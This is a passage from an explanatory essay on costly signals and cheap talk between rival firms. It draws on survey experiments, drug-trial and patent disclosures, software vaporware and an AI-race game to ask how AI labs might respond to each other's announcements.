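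A gap like this can stop senders from signaling. In the earlier example, the guarantee cost a strong lab 4 units and earned it 10 if Lab B understood what it meant. If Lab B understood it only a third of the time, the strong lab would expect to earn 3.3 units, less than the guarantee's cost, so it would no longer offer it.

People may also trust a message more because it took effort to send, even when that effort doesn't distinguish trustworthy senders from untrustworthy ones. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) varied how much work people had to do to send a promise. Recipients trusted promises more often when they took more work to send, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy, and recipients did not say they expected them to be when asked. An expensive launch event could similarly make a rival's managers more likely to act on a company's claims,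 even if they wouldn't say they considered the company more trustworthy.

Studies of international threats have found more support for costly signals, though with exceptions. In a 2018 survey experiment by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer, members of Israel's parliament rated a foreign leader as more determined after either a public threat or a military mobilization. The politicians disagreed about how much to infer, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this better than their military or political experience. In Quek's 2020 survey, described earlier, small costs made threats more believable to Americans only if the sender could recoup them. Quek also remarked in that study that policymakers who send costly signals rarely mention the logic of sunk costs.

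A signal's cost seems to matter less when a state is trying to reassure others. *Quick on the Draw* surveyed a representative sample of Americans about another country's troop movements. Respondents took the mobilization of a small part of its army as real evidence of hostility, but doubted its good intentions even when it withdrew a large part. Outsiders can observe troop movements, so the difference came from how people interpreted an act, not from doubt that it had happened. If officials judge AI developers the same way, they will take a boast about a stronger model more seriously than a delay like Anthropic's, even though the boast is cheap talk. But an army is a more obvious threat than a language model, and the survey did not ask about AI.

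### Drug trials and patent announcements

Drug development offers better evidence on how firms respond to news of a rival's progress. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used project-level data on clinical trials to study how companies responded when a competitor disclosed that it had begun an early trial, usually one of the first tests of a drug in people. Companies invested less in the same area of medicine after a disclosure by a strong rival and more after one by a weak rival. The response also depended on the strength of the company hearing the news and how relevant the news was to it.

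This fits models in which good news about a rival can either discourage or encourage a firm. Good trial results from a strong rival may mean that a company is likely to lose the race, while good results from a weak rival may show that the science is promising without posing much of a threat. If AI labs behave similarly, the leading labs would be more likely to pursue a surprising result if it came from a lab they consider weak than if it came from the front-runner.

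A scientific discovery that made one kind of treatment more promising cannot easily explain the whole pattern. It could lead both a weak rival and its competitors to invest, even if the competitors never saw the disclosure, but it should also have raised investment when the rival was strong.

The study also concerns claims that are hard to fake. A clinical trial needs patients, doctors and regulators' permission, so a company that invented one would probably be caught. Zhang's results therefore show how firms respond to progress they believe is real, but not whether they would believe a lab's unsupported statement.

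Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, studied press releases in which American firms announced that they had applied for a patent. Rivals cannot fully check such a claim at first, because the patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months. Until then, a rival may know that an invention exists without knowing how it works. A firm that lied would have no application to show later, and the paper's model assumes that only firms with a real invention make the announcement.

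In that model, an announcement can discourage a rival by making it fear infringing the patent. But if the two firms' research is very similar, the rival also learns from the announcement that its own project will probably work, so the firm does better to stay quiet. As the model predicts, the press releases were more common where firms' research seemed less similar, which Angenendt and Ganglmair judged by how much the firms' products overlapped. They were also more common in industries where a firm tends to cut back when its rival becomes stronger, and less common where it tends to fight back, for example by lowering prices.

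These findings show when firms chose to announce, and only indirectly how their rivals reacted. The leading AI labs work on very similar systems, so the model predicts more secrecy than they practice. They may make announcements because they also want to reach investors, customers and recruits, whom the model leaves out.

### Products that arrive late or never

Promising to release a product is easier than filing a patent application. *Vaporware* is the software industry's name for a product that a company announces long before it is ready and may never release. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* shows theoretically that a firm may announce a product untruthfully to keep competitors from developing the same thing. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, model such announcements as cheap talk and find that they can still reveal something about a product's quality if the firm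 has a reputation to protect.

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao reported in 2001 that 47 percent of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. Customers and rivals could not check the promised dates when they heard them, but they could see later whether the product had arrived.

A missed date does not show that the company was bluffing. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, 84 percent ran late, went over budget or lacked some planned features, and developers canceled more than 30 percent. Honest managers evidently often misjudge software projects. If a tenth of the announcements in Bayus and colleagues' sample had been bluffs that always came late, and 41 percent of the honest ones had also come late, the total would be 47 percent. The total would be the same if nobody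 had bluffed and honest managers had been slightly more optimistic.

Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found in 1997 that 101 firms lost an average of 5.25 percent of their market value, or $119.3 million, when they announced that a product would be late. Investors may have been reacting to lost sales as well as lost credibility, but either way the original promise was not quite cheap talk. A publicly traded AI lab that names a release date to discourage a rival risks a similar loss if it misses the date, whereas a lab that promises a breakthrough "soon" avoids that risk because nobody can tell when it is late.

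### A race with nothing to doubt

The field studies do not show how people in an AI race would respond if they knew exactly how far ahead a rival was. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose "Safe" development, which moved the company forward one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

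The player who was ahead at the end won a prize much larger than the payoff from any single round. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns, so the results that follow are less secure than results that test a prediction made in advance.

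Players responded most clearly to their opponent's last choice. If the two were level and the player had last chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80 percent. Falling behind had a weaker effect. When both had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect of falling behind was slightly negative. The paper's title therefore claims more about falling behind than the evidence supports.

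Each player could see the other's actual progress and earlier choices, so there were no claims to believe or doubt. The experiment shows what a lab might do once it was convinced that a rival was moving faster. It also made speeding up unusually attractive, because Unsafe paid more in every round and players could not quit. A real lab that heard it was hopelessly behind could quit to save money.

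### Did the announcement cause the move?

It is much harder to show that a real AI lab changed its plans because of a rival's claim. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to release a reasoning model called o3-mini around the end of January. It released the model on January 31, 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but o3-mini may not have been a response to R1, since its release matched the December plan.

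Coincidences like this are likely when labs release models often. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each of which releases a model about every two months, regardless of what the other labs do. At least one rival will release something within two weeks after an announcement about 60 percent of the time. An observer who counted these releases as reactions would wrongly conclude that the labs often respond to each other.

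Share prices move quickly, so researchers can compare a company's return on the day of an announcement with the return expected from the rest of the market. A single announcement is still unreliable evidence. If a rival's shares typically move 3 percent a day for unrelated reasons, and an AI claim moves them 1 percent, the noise is three times as large as the effect. Averaging over 100 independent announcements would reduce the noise to 0.3 percent, but researchers cannot treat announcements as independent when several labs make them in the same week.

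Prices also respond only to news that investors did not expect, and investors may take time to notice it. Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1 and about a month after it published V3's training cost, so we cannot tell from the date which event led investors to sell.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying disclosures whose content and timing the firm did not choose. A 1999 American law required the patent office to publish most patent applications after 18 months. Angenendt and Ganglmair describe a 2021 study of this change by Jinhwan Kim and Kristen Valentine. It found that the law's effect on a firm's innovation depended on whether the firm gained more from reading others' applications than it lost by revealing its own. But published applications contain technical detail that rivals can examine, so the study provides little evidence about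 how firms respond to boasts.

A leak comes closer to such a test for AI claims because the lab whose work leaks did not choose when the news came out. The rumor that preceded OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was a leak of this kind, though its new model's test results also gave OpenAI a reason to try the problem.
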